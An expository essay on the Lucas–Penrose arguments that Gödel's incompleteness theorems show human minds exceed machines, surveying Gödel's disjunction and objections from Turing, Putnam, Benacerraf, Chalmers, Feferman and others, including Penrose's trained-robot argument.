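# The Lucas–Penrose arguments from Gödel's theorem against machine intelligence, and what they imply for AI forecasts

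## Gödel's theorems and what they say about machines

The Lucas–Penrose arguments are attempts to prove, from a theorem of mathematical logic, that no computer can do everything a human mind can do. The philosopher J.R. Lucas published his version in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose gave others in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if either man is right then "strong artificial intelligence" is false, meaning that nobody could build, even in principle, a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being.

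Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem is about formal systems, not minds or computers. The Lucas–Penrose arguments therefore have to connect machines to formal systems, and this step is solid.

### Formal systems and machines

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further formulas from them, all precise enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula in a proof is a theorem.

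The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, successor (S, "the next number after"), addition and multiplication, plus the usual logical vocabulary. A few axioms fix how these behave. For example, zero is not the successor of any number, and x + S(y) = S(x + y). PA also includes induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, whether a sentence is one of them can be checked mechanically.

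A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is sound if it proves only truths. An inconsistent system is useless because, in classical logic, it proves every statement in its language.

Everyone in this debate uses "machine" to mean a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer with a finite program and unlimited memory and time. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, explains how to turn a machine that prints statements of arithmetic into a formal system. The machine's initial assumptions become the axioms, and its finitely many types of operation become the rules. A record of the machine's run is then a formal proof, and the statements it can produce are the theorems. This still works if the machine chooses randomly among permitted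 steps, because every statement it might print can be counted as a theorem. Conversely, a computer can list every theorem of a given formal system by going through all finite texts in order, checking which are proofs in that system, and recording what they prove.

Gödel credited Turing's work with making his own result fully general. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, quotes a 1963 note in which Gödel credits Turing with the first "unquestionably adequate" definition of a formal system. The logician Solomon Feferman also accepts that formal systems and Turing machines are equivalent, but Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, adds that this is a poor description of mathematical work, since no mathematician finds proofs by searching through all possible ones. That is surely true, but it does not affect the Lucas–Penrose arguments, which concern only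 the statements produced.

### The two theorems

Gödel's device was to give every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. For a formal system F, the relation "y is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code x" becomes an arithmetical relation, Proof(x, y), and for any two particular numbers a finite calculation settles whether it holds. Gödel then constructed a sentence G(F), with code number g, which PA proves equivalent to this:

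for every number y, not Proof(g, y).

So G(F) states that F does not prove G(F). The consistency of F can also be expressed as an arithmetical sentence, Con(F), which states that no number codes a proof in F of "0 = 1". Both sentences are equivalent to saying that a certain search will never end, and Penrose calls sentences of this kind P-sentences.

With F any formal system that contains PA, the theorems run as follows in Feferman's statement of them.

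*First incompleteness theorem.* If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F). If F is also 1-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G(F) either.

*Second incompleteness theorem.* PA proves "if Con(F), then G(F)". Hence, if F is consistent, F does not prove Con(F).

A system is 1-consistent if it never proves that a computation halts when it actually runs forever. Gödel assumed something slightly stronger, and J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which plain consistency is enough. The first theorem also holds for some systems weaker than PA, but they must contain enough arithmetic. The theory of addition without multiplication is complete, and so is the usual formal version of Euclidean geometry.

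The proof of the first part is short once the coding is in place.

1. Suppose F proves G(F). Then a proof exists, and it has some code number p.
2. Checking that p codes a proof of G(F) is a finite calculation. F contains PA, which can carry out any such calculation, so F proves Proof(g, p).
3. F also proves G(F), by supposition, and G(F) states that no number at all stands in that relation to g. So F proves "not Proof(g, p)".
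4. F has now proved a statement and its negation, and is inconsistent.

A consistent F, then, does not prove G(F). But that is exactly what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

This argument is itself elementary. It describes how to turn one finite proof into another, and since proofs have code numbers, PA can reproduce it as reasoning about numbers. PA therefore proves the conditional "if Con(F), then G(F)", and so does F, which contains PA. (The converse is trivial, since F is consistent if there is anything it fails to prove.) If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F), which no consistent F can do. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove Con(F).

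A machine can do all the reasoning that leads a person from the consistency of F to G(F). A computer can write out G(F) from a description of F, and F proves that G(F) holds if F is consistent. But a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. The common claim that people can see the truth of G(F) while the machine cannot therefore requires people to know, on some other ground, that F is consistent. If F is inconsistent, it proves everything, including G(F), and G(F) is false.

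Few mathematicians would hesitate to call PA consistent. The second theorem rules out only a proof of Con(PA) inside PA, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conclusive argument for consistency by other means is possible for many theories. A mechanical procedure can produce a Gödel sentence for any machine, but that sentence is guaranteed to be true only if the machine is consistent. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng 2019) proves that no mechanical procedure can separate the machines with consistent output from the rest.

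### Adding consistency as an axiom

An obvious repair is to add Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom. The stronger system, PA₁, proves Con(PA) in one line and G(PA) in a few more. But PA₁ is also a formal system with its own consistency statement, and the second theorem applies to it just as it did to PA.

| System | Axioms | Consistency statements it proves | What it misses, if consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
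| PA | the axioms of arithmetic | none for PA or anything stronger | Con(PA) |
| PA₁ | PA and Con(PA) | Con(PA) | Con(PA₁) |
| PA₂ | PA₁ and Con(PA₁) | Con(PA), Con(PA₁) | Con(PA₂) |
| PAω | PA and the whole series Con(PA), Con(PA₁), Con(PA₂) … | every one in the series | Con(PAω) |

Even with the entire infinite series of additions, as in the last row, a machine still has a Gödel sentence. It cannot hold an infinite list, so it must have a rule that generates the list, here "for each system already reached, add its consistency statement". A system given by a rule is a formal system like any other, with its own code for proofs and its own Gödel sentence.

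PAω proves Con(PA₁), Con(PA₂) and each of the others separately, but it does not prove the general statement that every PAₙ is consistent. That statement would imply that PAω is consistent. Any proof is finite, so a contradiction in PAω would use only finitely many of the added axioms and would already be a contradiction in some PAₙ. Adding Con(PAω) as an axiom gives a stronger theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

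If PA is sound, Con(PA) is true, so adding it to PA gives another sound system, PA₁, and the same reasoning applies to every later system in the sequence. Feferman, correcting a slip of Penrose's, shows that consistency alone is not enough. Let F be PA plus the *negation* of Con(PA). F is consistent, because PA does not prove Con(PA). Now add Con(F). If F is consistent then so is PA, which is part of it, so the new system proves both Con(PA) and its negation and is inconsistent. Cheng calls it an illusion that consistency alone lets one keep adding consistency statements forever. The starting system must be at least 1-consistent. Someone who trusts every system in the sequence therefore needs to know more than that the first is consistent, and that further knowledge needs a source.

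Turing studied ladders of this kind in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He showed that one can reach every true P-sentence by continuing through further infinite stages. But Feferman and Penrose agree that no algorithm can lay down all the stages in advance, and at some stages the climber has to recognize without a rule that the next step is legitimate. Turing's theorem does not show how far human beings can do that.

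### Turing's answer and Gödel's disjunction

The idea that results like these set the mind above machines is older than Lucas's argument. In 1939, Gödel told a logic class at the University of Notre Dame that a machine would never be able to replace the human mind. He was relying on a related result, that no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas of elementary logic are valid.

Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game (now usually called the Turing test), lists this argument among the objections to thinking machines and calls it "the mathematical objection". He states it in terms of his own theorem. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, one can describe a second machine, related to the first in a fairly simple way. If asked whether the second machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything, the first will answer wrongly or never answer.

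Turing's short reply is that people have only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He went on to admit that catching a machine in an error gives people "a certain feeling of superiority", but wrote that they give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased about it. The triumph is also over only one machine: "There would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines." Some person may be cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, but another machine may be cleverer than that person.

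The last of these points is the weakest, as Lucas saw. Mechanism, the thesis that a Turing machine can fully capture the mind, requires some *single* machine to be our equal. If we could outdo every candidate, none of them would be that machine, even if others were cleverer. The remark about mistakes matters more than it seems to, because the theorem constrains only consistent systems, and a creature that errs may not be consistent. Lucas also still has to answer the short reply. He has to show that we can settle the critical question for a machine equal to ourselves, and therefore that we know such a machine is consistent.

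Turing argued in his 1939 paper that, because of Gödel's theorem, no fixed set of rules can replace the mathematician's intuitive judgments. On Sieg's reading, he differed from Gödel in the research programme he drew from this. In a 1948 report, Turing called the part of intelligence that goes beyond following rules "initiative", and set the task of finding out what it is in people and copying it in machines.

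Gödel gave his considered view in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, and it was more guarded than his remark at Notre Dame. He claimed that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable for it, or both. He did not claim to have shown that the mind is not a machine.

The argument concerns an idealized mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and whose errors are all corrected, so that everything this mathematician proves is true. Suppose that some machine F produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that the mathematician can prove. Then F proves only truths and is consistent, so Con(F) is true and F does not prove it. The mathematician therefore cannot prove Con(F) either, and cannot prove its negation, because the negation is false. Con(F) is then a definite question about whole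 numbers that no human proof could ever settle. So if the mind is a machine, absolutely unsolvable problems exist.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes how carefully Gödel kept to this. Gödel held that nobody can consistently say of a given set of axioms both "I see with certainty that these are all correct" and "they contain all of mathematics", because seeing that they are correct already yields a truth beyond them, namely their consistency. But he allowed that a machine equal to us might exist, in which case we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. The mind would then be, in his words, "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and would mistake that inability for boundlessness. Gödel was convinced that the first half of the disjunction is true and the second false, but he did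 not think he could prove either. He called only the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and later logicians have derived it from explicit axioms about provability and truth. Lucas and Penrose claim the first half outright, so they need a reason to reject the possibility of a machine that equals us and whose correctness we cannot establish. Gödel did not think he had such a reason.

Even the disjunction may assume too much. Introducing the lecture when it appeared in print in 1995, the logician George Boolos warned of a gap between the theorem, that no machine of a certain kind can print a certain sentence, and any conclusion about what follows if the human mind is a finite machine. In a passage that Feferman quotes with approval, Boolos says it is not obvious what it means to call a mind a Turing machine, and that to speak of a machine as representing a mind is "to leave entirely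 open just how it is so represented". In practice, mathematicians guess, make mistakes and retract claims, so somebody has to decide which of their statements count as theorems of the system. A program that simulated a mathematician's brain cell by cell would follow rules about cells, and those rules need not include any axiom of arithmetic. One could still collect the arithmetical statements that the simulated mathematician firmly asserts, and that collection would have a Gödel sentence if it was consistent.

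## Can we see that a machine equal to us is consistent? Lucas's argument and Penrose's first

With F for the formal system that corresponds to a given machine, the argument that Lucas published in 1961 runs as follows.

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true.
2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, F does not prove its Gödel sentence, G(F).
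3. We can see that G(F) is true.
4. So we can do something this machine cannot do, and we are not this machine.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so mechanism is false.

Lucas explains the last step as a game. The mechanist first names one definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then finds something a mind can do that the machine cannot, which is to produce the machine's Gödel sentence as true. The mechanist may repair the machine, and Lucas may look for a gap in the repaired one. The gap may be trivial, because Lucas is trying to show only that the mind is *different* from the machine named. Turing's remark about triumphing over all machines at once is therefore not an objection to his argument.

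A mechanist might give the machine an operation that keeps adding Gödel sentences, but the enlarged machine has a gap too, as PAω does. Since no program can supply notations for all the infinite stages of such a series, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suspected that human minds would run out of notations too. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first given as a talk in 1990, Lucas (2003) replies that this is the mechanist's problem, since the mind only has to go one step beyond the latest machine. He is right that one step is enough, but it is safe only for someone who knows that the latest machine is consistent, so the argument depends on premise 3.

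### Who can see that the Gödel sentence is true?

The machine can prove, as we can, that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and computers have checked complete formal proofs of Gödel's theorem. The statistician I.J. Good, a critic of Lucas, writes in *Human and Machine Logic* (Good 2003) that someone who understands the construction will believe the Gödel sentence if he believes the system is consistent.

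We have good reason to believe that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved it using a form of induction that extends beyond the ordinary numbers and that PA cannot justify. Lucas cites this proof to show that people can step outside a system and vouch for its consistency. However, he has to do this for any machine that a mechanist might name, and he admits that he has no general recipe. If he asserts the Gödel sentence of every machine, he will sometimes assert a falsehood, because some machines are inconsistent. Stanisław Krajewski, in the journal issue *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), gives a general theorem that anyone who systematically applies Lucas's procedure becomes inconsistent.

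The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the problem of consistency when Lucas first tried the argument on him. He later pointed out that Lucas is entitled to say "I can see that if F is consistent, G(F) is true", but needs "If F is consistent, I can see that G(F) is true", which does not follow. Similarly, I may see that if the coin in a closed box shows heads, I have won a bet, but it does not follow that if the coin shows heads, I can see that I have won.

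In *Satan stultified*, a 1968 rejoinder, Lucas (2003) answers that the mechanist supplies the missing premise. Anyone who claims that F is Lucas's equal must hold that F is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything and Lucas does not assert everything. So Lucas asks the mechanist whether F can prove its Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, F is inconsistent and is not a model of a mind. If the answer is no, there is something F does not prove, so F is consistent and Lucas can assert G(F). In *The Gödelian Argument*, a 1996 talk, Lucas (2003) compares this to a pair of Oxford examinations in which a machine must pass the first, on consistency, before it can take the second, which it fails.

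This may defeat an incautious opponent in debate, but it does not show that a mind differs from a machine. In his retrospect, Lucas says that the machine's consistency rests "on the word of the mechanist" and not on the mind's mathematical ability. But a machine given the same information, by adding Con(F) to its axioms, will also derive G(F). Lucas can object that adding an axiom makes it a different machine, but by the same standard, learning that F is consistent makes Lucas different from the mind the mechanist claimed to have modelled. The mechanist may also not know whether F is consistent. Lucas would send such a mechanist away to find out, but mechanism is only the thesis that some machine is our equal, and it does not require that anyone can vouch for the machine's consistency.

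### Inconsistent machines and fallible people

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that human beings are machines, but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system proves its Gödel sentence along with everything else, so Lucas's test cannot distinguish it from a person. Lucas grants that people contradict themselves, but he calls them "not so much inconsistent as fallible". He compares their contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions, not its normal operation, because people drop a contradiction when they notice it and are not willing to say just anything.

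Yet a computer that contradicts itself need not output every statement either. In *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (McDermott 1995), the computer scientist Drew McDermott imagines a program that answers almost every statement P with "P and not-P", but correctly answers "False" to "The earth is flat". Classical logic lets one derive anything from a contradiction, but a computer need not be programmed to do so. Lucas had considered machines with a safeguard, such as a rule to reject the longer of two proofs whenever their conclusions conflict. He objects that such a machine would accept a form of inference on one occasion and reject it on another, merely to avoid a contradiction. That is a fair criticism of the machine's rationality, but it does not show that the machine's statements would differ from ours.

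The logician Hartley Rogers had a better proposal. His machine would adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas replies that the machine might adopt the negation of its own Gödel sentence, which would leave it consistent but wrong. He adds that if the machine chooses its new axioms by rule, Gödel's method applies to it again.

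The second reply works against a machine that only adds axioms, but not against every machine that can also withdraw them. One such machine is a program that goes through the list of all computations and announces that each one will never halt. It keeps running them all, and if one halts, it withdraws that announcement. The program eventually announces every true P-sentence and never withdraws it, and it eventually withdraws every false one. So in the long run it is right about the Gödel sentence of every formal system. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because no mechanical procedure can list just the announcements that will stand. The announcements are only guesses, not proofs, but the example shows that a fallible machine that corrects itself can escape the limits on a machine that only lists theorems.

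Lucas's account of human reasoning is close to this. In 1968 he described a rational agent's output as a series of formal systems, each replacing an earlier one when a contradiction turns up. He added that no one can formalize the principle behind the series, "in view of the Gödelian argument", but this assumes that the argument already works. He also called our belief in our own consistency a decision and "an act of faith", without which we could not think. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we might have to assume that we are consistent and still be inconsistent. Resolving to remove contradictions does not guarantee that we have found them all.

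### Which machine are we?

C.H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compares the argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent, and if he does not, it is true and everyone else can say so. Yet nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind from ours. The parallel is imperfect because G(F) is an ordinary statement about numbers, while Whiteley's sentence relies on the vaguer idea of what a person can consistently assert. Penrose complains that such sentences are too close to "This sentence is false". Even so, the example shows that someone's inability to assert a sentence about themselves that others can assert does not prove a difference in kind.

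Paul Benacerraf's criticism, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf 2003), which first appeared in 1967, is more damaging. He rebuilds Lucas's argument as a formal derivation to find out what it really proves. Let S be everything I can prove, together with its logical consequences, and take it that I can prove only truths. Let W be the set of statements that a certain machine can prove. Now suppose three things:

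- (a) I can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- (b) I can prove that everything in W is also in S.
- (c) Everything in S is in W.

Since I prove only truths, S is consistent, and I can prove this by the same reasoning. By (b), I can therefore prove that W is consistent, and by (a) I can express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). By (c), the machine also proves Con(W), so W is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But W is part of S, so S is inconsistent too, which contradicts the starting point.

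At least one of the three suppositions must therefore be false. Lucas concludes that it is (c), and that he can prove things the machine cannot. But (b) may just as well be the false one. In that case the machine can prove everything I can, but I cannot prove that I can match it. "If I am a Turing machine," Benacerraf writes, "then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." He notes that it matters how one comes across the machine. I need to know its program to write down its Gödel sentence, and I cannot learn the program by watching the output of a sealed box.

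Lucas objects that "you are some machine, but I won't say which" is an empty claim. But it would be false if no program could match a human mathematician, so it is not empty. Lucas also accuses Benacerraf of a kind of inconsistency, because Benacerraf says he is some machine while knowing, for each particular machine, an argument that he is not that one. But Lucas has such an argument only for machines that satisfy (b), and Benacerraf's point is that he may be unable to prove (b) for the machine that matters.

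In his 1996 talk, Lucas considers the worry that a program equal to a mind would be too complicated for him to read. He says other mathematicians and computers could help him. Their help would make it easier to work out the Gödel sentence, which is a mechanical task anyway, but it would not tell him whether the program was consistent.

### Penrose's first argument

Penrose states his argument more carefully. He applies it to the methods that mathematicians share, not to one person's mind, and he uses Turing's version of the theorem. Let C₀, C₁, C₂, … list all the computations that take a single number as input. Let A be a sound algorithm for recognizing computations that never halt, meaning that, given two numbers q and n, A halts only if C_q never halts on input n.

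1. Running A on the pair (n, n) is itself a computation that starts from a single number, n. So it is somewhere on the list, say as C_k.
2. C_k started from k is therefore the same computation as A running on the pair (k, k).
3. If this computation halted, then, since A is sound, C_k started from k would never halt. But that is the same computation. So it never halts.
4. We now know that C_k started from k never halts, but A does not report this.

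Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and reach a true P-sentence that A misses. Penrose concludes that human mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to establish mathematical truths. Replying to nine commentaries on *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) says that none of them disputed this conclusion. McDermott calls it "correct but harmless to AI research", arguing that nobody should expect a program as good as human mathematicians to be less fallible than they are. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, also accepts it, but notes that it leaves open the case Gödel had allowed for, in which a sound system F matches our reasoning powers but we cannot establish its soundness.

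So Penrose needs a further argument against algorithms that are not knowably sound. He allows that such an algorithm might exist, but thinks it very implausible. If a formal system F captured our mathematical reasoning, he argues, we would see that each of its axioms was true. We would also see that each of its rules was valid, because it is hard to believe that our firmest conclusions depend on rules we find dubious. But then we would know that F was sound, and the first conclusion would rule F out.

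Chalmers replies that a simulation of a human brain would be a huge computation that took in a statement and eventually answered yes or no, not a set of self-evident axioms and rules. A lemma by the logician William Craig shows that some system of axioms and rules would give the same results, but its rules might be as complicated as the original program. We would have no particular reason to doubt those rules, but we could not check that they were valid.

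Putnam made a similar objection in 1995. Penrose had discussed rules simple enough for us to grasp fully and programs too long for anyone to write down, but Putnam pointed to the programs in between. Suppose that a program the length of a telephone book matches the mathematical output of an idealized mathematician. We could print it and turn it into a formal system whose only rule is to run the program and accept whatever it prints. Nobody would understand the program well enough to tell whether the rule was sound. Penrose's claim that mathematicians are unlikely to follow rules they cannot justify is plausible only for rules short enough to understand.

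We might still learn from studying the brain that F captures our reasoning, and infer that F is sound because we are. Chalmers answers that this would use outside information. Gödel's theorem limits what F can prove from its own resources, so there is no contradiction if a creature whose unaided reasoning matches F learns from laboratory evidence that F is consistent.

Feferman is convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he writes that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen this conviction, and that people who favour such models will find some ground for dismissing it. He also questions Penrose's view that we come to know a system is sound by understanding what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Logicians can sometimes reduce the consistency of one system to that of another that they have better reason to trust. This also gives them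 a reason to accept the first system's Gödel sentence, without any direct insight into, say, a universe of infinite sets.

Penrose replies that he needs only P-sentences, which are definitely true or false even on a very modest view of mathematical truth. This largely answers the worry about infinite sets, but not the one about the telephone book, because a P-sentence can be definitely true even if we have no way to find out.

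### Errors, ideals and evolution

McDermott's main objection is that mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and the error in it stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood exposed it. Penrose wants to set such mistakes aside and consider only conclusions that mathematicians regard as "unassailable". McDermott asks what this means. If it means only that mathematicians feel certain, they can still be wrong. Nor can it mean provable in some fixed formal system, because Penrose denies that any such system captures mathematical understanding.

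Penrose replies that mathematical errors are correctable. Kempe's attempt even supplied an important ingredient of the proof that succeeded in 1976. Penrose says the standard that matters is an ideal one, by which mathematicians can normally tell, given enough time, whether an argument is right. He claims that this ideal lies beyond computation. He concedes that it may seem "not unreasonable" to suppose that mathematicians could be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but objects that this would not explain how they manage to approach it. However, the program that withdraws its false announcements also approaches a standard that no algorithm can meet, the complete list of true P-sentences. It does so very crudely and does not explain how people find proofs, but it shows that approaching a non-computable ideal is not in itself evidence of a non-computable process.

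Penrose also tries to filter out the errors of an imaginary robot mathematician. If its mistakes are partly due to chance, one could simulate the robot with every possible set of random inputs and keep only the conclusions that most versions mark as unassailable. McDermott doubts that we could ever be confident that such a huge simulation was sound, since the robots might need simulated teachers, colleagues and a whole world to live in. A vote also would not remove mistakes that most of the robots share, such as the one Kempe made, which his contemporaries shared for eleven years.

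Penrose's remaining reply is that he finds it hard to believe natural selection produced an algorithm that captures human mathematical understanding. Such an algorithm would have to handle questions far beyond the standard axioms of set theory, because people can apply Gödel's procedure to those axioms too, and such questions made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival. He suggests that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. But a mechanist can also say that evolution favoured a general capacity, which people later applied to set theory. Penrose answers that if understanding were simple and computational, the Gödel argument would apply to it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding is a short program we could read and check. However, natural selection has no tendency to produce programs that people can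 read, and the reply does not count against a long and tangled one.

Penrose also argues that engineers could not build such an algorithm without knowing how. If they trained a robot to do mathematics, they would know the training procedure and could in principle write down the formal system that resulted. Perhaps they could, but Putnam's objection applies again, because they might not be able to tell that the system was sound. Penrose's second argument tries to avoid this difficulty by deriving the soundness of F from the assumption that F captures our reasoning.

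## Penrose's second argument: supposing that I am a given machine

Penrose's first argument fails if some program matches our mathematics but we cannot tell that the program is sound. His second argument, from a later part of *Shadows of the Mind*, does not require anyone to inspect the program. It supposes that I am the program and infers that, since I am sound, the program is too. Cheng calls it the most sophisticated and promising argument of its kind, but Penrose found that Chalmers was the only one of his nine commentators who had discussed it in detail.

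Penrose uses "I am F" as shorthand for "the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use". Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. F′ adds only "I am F", which is true by supposition. A sound system with a true axiom added is still sound, so F′ is sound.
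4. F′ is therefore consistent, and its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove G(F′).
6. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F captures everything I can work out, so F proves this conditional too. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

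The argument needs F′ as well as F. If I reasoned only about F, I would learn that if I am F, then G(F) is true. Because "I am F" is not one of F's axioms, F could prove that conditional without proving G(F), so no contradiction would follow.

Chalmers answered the first argument partly by noting that laboratory evidence about our brains is outside information that F does not have. The second argument avoids this answer because F′ includes that information. Chalmers reads the argument as starting from "I *know* that I am F", in which case it shows only that I cannot know which system I am. Even that would be awkward for mechanists, since brain scientists could then never discover which program we run. Penrose replies that merely supposing I am F is enough. He is right about this, because none of the seven steps uses the claim that I know I am F. If the steps are valid, no formal system that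 anyone could describe to us is our equal.

### Robots that know how they were trained

In the book, Penrose presents the argument as a story about robots. Engineers build them using a set of computational procedures, M, which can include teaching, trial and error, simulated evolution and chance. The robots become excellent mathematicians, but nobody can understand the resulting programs. When a robot regards a P-sentence as established beyond doubt, it marks the sentence with a star.

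The engineers can write M down even if they cannot understand what it produced. A computer could therefore, in principle, simulate the robots' whole history and list every P-sentence they would ever star. A second list would contain the P-sentences that the robots would star if they supposed that they were products of M. Penrose calls the formal system for this second list Q_M(M), and it serves as F′.

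The engineers show M to the robots. The robots reason that if M produced them, everything they star on that supposition is true, so the Gödel sentence of Q_M(M) is true and is not on the list. But they have just established this sentence on the same supposition, so it should be on the list. They conclude that M did not produce them. Since M did produce them, Penrose infers that no such robots are possible.

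This version matters for systems produced by learning. The engineers who train a large neural network know the training program, the data and the random numbers it used, but they cannot read the billions of numerical settings that result. That obscurity is a good defence against Penrose's first argument but not against this one, because the robots need to know only M, which is short and readable by comparison. If they learned from the real world, M must also include a simulation of that world. However, the argument requires the robots to be certain that everything they star is true, so it does not apply to a trained system that is merely reliable and regards none of its conclusions as beyond doubt.

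### A contradiction that does not need a machine

Chalmers thinks the second argument avoids the obvious flaws of Lucas's argument and of Penrose's first, but he objects to the assumption that we know we are sound. McCullough (1995) made this objection in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, and Chalmers turns it into a short derivation.

Take any reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, and write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A". Chalmers makes three plain assumptions about what the reasoner can assert with certainty, and then adds a fourth, that the reasoner asserts its own consistency:

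1. If the reasoner can assert A, it can also assert B(A).
2. It can assert that if B(A) and B(if A then C), then B(C).
3. It can assert that if B(A), then B(B(A)).
4. It can assert that B(0 = 1) is false.

Gödel's coding method gives a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can then assert each of the following lines, which are a slightly shortened version of Chalmers's derivation.

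5. G if and only if not B(G).
6. If B(G), then B(not B(G)). This follows from 5, using 1 and 2.
7. If B(G), then B(B(G)). This is a case of 3.
8. If B(G), then B(0 = 1). By 6 and 7, a reasoner who believed G would believe both a statement and its negation, and everything follows from that.
9. Not B(G), from 4 and 8.
10. G, from 5 and 9.
11. B(G), from 10 and 1.
12. B(0 = 1), from 8 and 11.

Line 12 contradicts line 4. No step in the derivation depends on the reasoner being a computer, so a mathematician with the non-computational insight that Penrose believes in would reach the same contradiction.

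A contradiction refutes a supposition only if the other premises are consistent without it. Penrose blames the supposition that I am F, but Chalmers derives a contradiction without it, from premises that Penrose also relies on. Chalmers concludes that we should give up the fourth premise. We may be sound, but we cannot be certain of it in the way that we are certain of a proof.

### Penrose's reply: only P-sentences

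Penrose finds it hard to accept that mathematicians cannot trust their own methods, since the point of a proof is to produce belief. He thinks the contradiction arises because Chalmers allows beliefs about any kind of statement. He compares this to set theory, where one can safely reason about sets and sets of sets, but not about the set of all sets.

He therefore restricts belief to P-sentences. A reasoner that asserts a P-sentence exactly when it is true could not be a computer, but the description is consistent. The reasoner may also reflect privately that all its assertions are true. Chalmers's sentence G is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert it and no contradiction follows. This is a good answer to the derivation because it shows that a limited kind of self-trust is consistent.

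The restriction to P-sentences does not save the second argument. G(F′) is a P-sentence, but "I am F" and "if I am F, then G(F′)" are not, because they are about what human beings can prove and not only about whether a computation halts. If F has to match me only on P-sentences, it need not prove that conditional, so step 6 fails. Step 3 also fails, because F′ proves a P-sentence S exactly when F proves "if I am F, then S", and being right about P-sentences does not guarantee that F is right about such conditionals. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds that the same two steps fail even if the restriction allows every sentence of arithmetic.

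The robot version partly addresses this problem. Q_M(M) covers the P-sentences that the robots would star on the supposition M, so it takes account of conditionals beginning "if M produced us". But the robots must then be certain that all those conditionals are true, which goes beyond the trust in plain P-sentences that Penrose defended. A mechanist can instead conclude that if M produced the robots, and they are sound, then they do not have that certainty.

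### Truth and paradox

Later logicians tried to write the argument out in full. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that it seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and of what people can know. An unrestricted notion of truth applies even to sentences that themselves use the word "true". Such notions lead to paradoxes like that of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", so if the argument relies on them, its premises are inconsistent. Shapiro adds that the usual restrictions on these notions either make Penrose's reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

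Stern's line-by-line version derives the inconsistency from two principles about absolute provability. A statement is absolutely provable if an idealized mathematician could prove it. The principles are that whatever is absolutely provable is true, and that whatever we have proved is absolutely provable. The argument applies them to a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is not absolutely provable". If D were absolutely provable, it would be true, and so not absolutely provable. Hence D is not absolutely provable. Since D is equivalent to this conclusion, we have proved D, so by the second principle D is absolutely provable, which is a contradiction. John Myhill and Richard Montague published results of this kind in the early 1960s.

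According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel said that if one could clear up such paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". Stern tries to clear them up by stating the argument's principles with an explicit truth predicate, but the principles about truth that the argument then needs are inconsistent. Limiting some of them to sentences that do not contain the word "true" does not help. He concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of Penrose's argument.

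In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) examines Gödel's hope using a system called DTK, which extends a theory of truth by Feferman. DTK allows sentences about the truth of other sentences about truth, and it uses a further notion, determinateness, to separate out those that could lead to paradox. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but the liar sentence is not. A sentence that DTK proves counts as knowable only if DTK also proves that it is determinate.

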